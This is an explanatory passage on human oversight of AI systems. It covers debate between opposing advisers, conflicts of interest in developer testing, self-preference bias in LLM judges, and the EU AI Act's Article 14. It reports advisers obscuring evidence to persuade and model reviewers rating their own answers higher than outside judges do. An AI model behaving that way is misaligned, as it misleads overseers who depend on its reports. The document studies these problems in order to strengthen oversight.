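When an adviser argues for its assigned side regardless of the facts, its conclusion is not evidence, so a judge has to rely on its arguments alone. The adviser can choose those arguments for how well they persuade. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier experiments with human advisers in which many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

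When a second adviser argues the other side, an overseer can learn from what that adviser leaves out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some study links the sleep supplement to liver damage. An adviser working for the manufacturer would never mention such a study, so if it is the only adviser, its silence tells the overseer nothing. Suppose there is also an opposing adviser who would find the study and bring it up 80% of the time if it existed. If the opponent doesn't mention one, the chance that there is no such study rises from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2), or about 83%. The overseer only needs to know that the opponent would have used the study if it could. She doesn't need to know who pays the first adviser or how strongly that affects its answers.

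If the opponent would find the study only 30% of the time, its silence raises the chance to 0.59. An opponent's usefulness therefore depends on its own expertise. Two copies of the same model may both be unaware of the study, or may share a bias that neither has an incentive to expose. The overseer also has to understand the objection, which is easier when it relies on a quotation from a story than on a paper about liver enzymes.

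Hearing both sides can also make a strong case look weaker than it is. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who had read arguments for both answers were right slightly more often than the others, but the probabilities they gave were less accurate by a standard scoring rule.

### Conflicts of interest in the testing

An overseer who can't judge the content will want to see the system's test results, but the developer has often run those tests itself and has an interest in good scores.

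Developers haven't exaggerated their scores much on at least one well-known test. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the scores developers reported on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with scores from its own runs. For models released between 2023 and 2025, most developers' figures were close to the independent ones. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public test like this, so a developer that inflated its score would probably be caught. That isn't true of safety tests on unreleased models, which outsiders can't repeat without the developer's help.

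OpenAI says that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), those who tested GPT-5 before its release had signed confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish what they had found in that period, though they were free to publish independent tests of the released model. The approval requirement protects trade secrets, and one assessor did publish its full report. But an overseer can infer much less from the silence of an assessor who needs permission to speak than from the silence of an opponent who is free to object.

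Developers may also choose who assesses them, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead, so that the risk is judged by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate it.

Organisations that have too much AI output for people to read often use another model to review it, and the reviewer may favour its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Concealing which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the models seem to favour their own way of answering rather than answers labelled as theirs. Human overseers most want help with long outputs, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation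 of Large Language Models* (2026) found that on health and coding tasks the bias grew with the length of the output, perhaps because longer outputs are harder to evaluate.

A model that prefers its own answers may have written the best ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that early studies confused this with bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* largely avoids the problem by comparing a model's verdict on its own answer with outside judges' verdicts on the same answer, though the outside judges could have missed a real merit. An AI reviewer doesn't profit from its verdict as a company would, but an overseer should discount the verdict as they would a company's, or get the review from another developer's model.

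### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The article also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

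Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date an amending law postponed it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

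The emphasis on awareness looks optimistic. The doctors in Pakistan had completed a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, yet they still failed to catch some faulty recommendations. Being able to override answers is of little use to people who can't tell which ones are wrong, so a developer that wants oversight to work would do better to flag doubtful outputs case by case, as the traffic lights did.

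The Act will also give overseers some information about the source, because Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions that state a system's accuracy and known risks. Overseers do not have to read these instructions before they read the output. A hospital or bank could easily set its review software to record which they open first.
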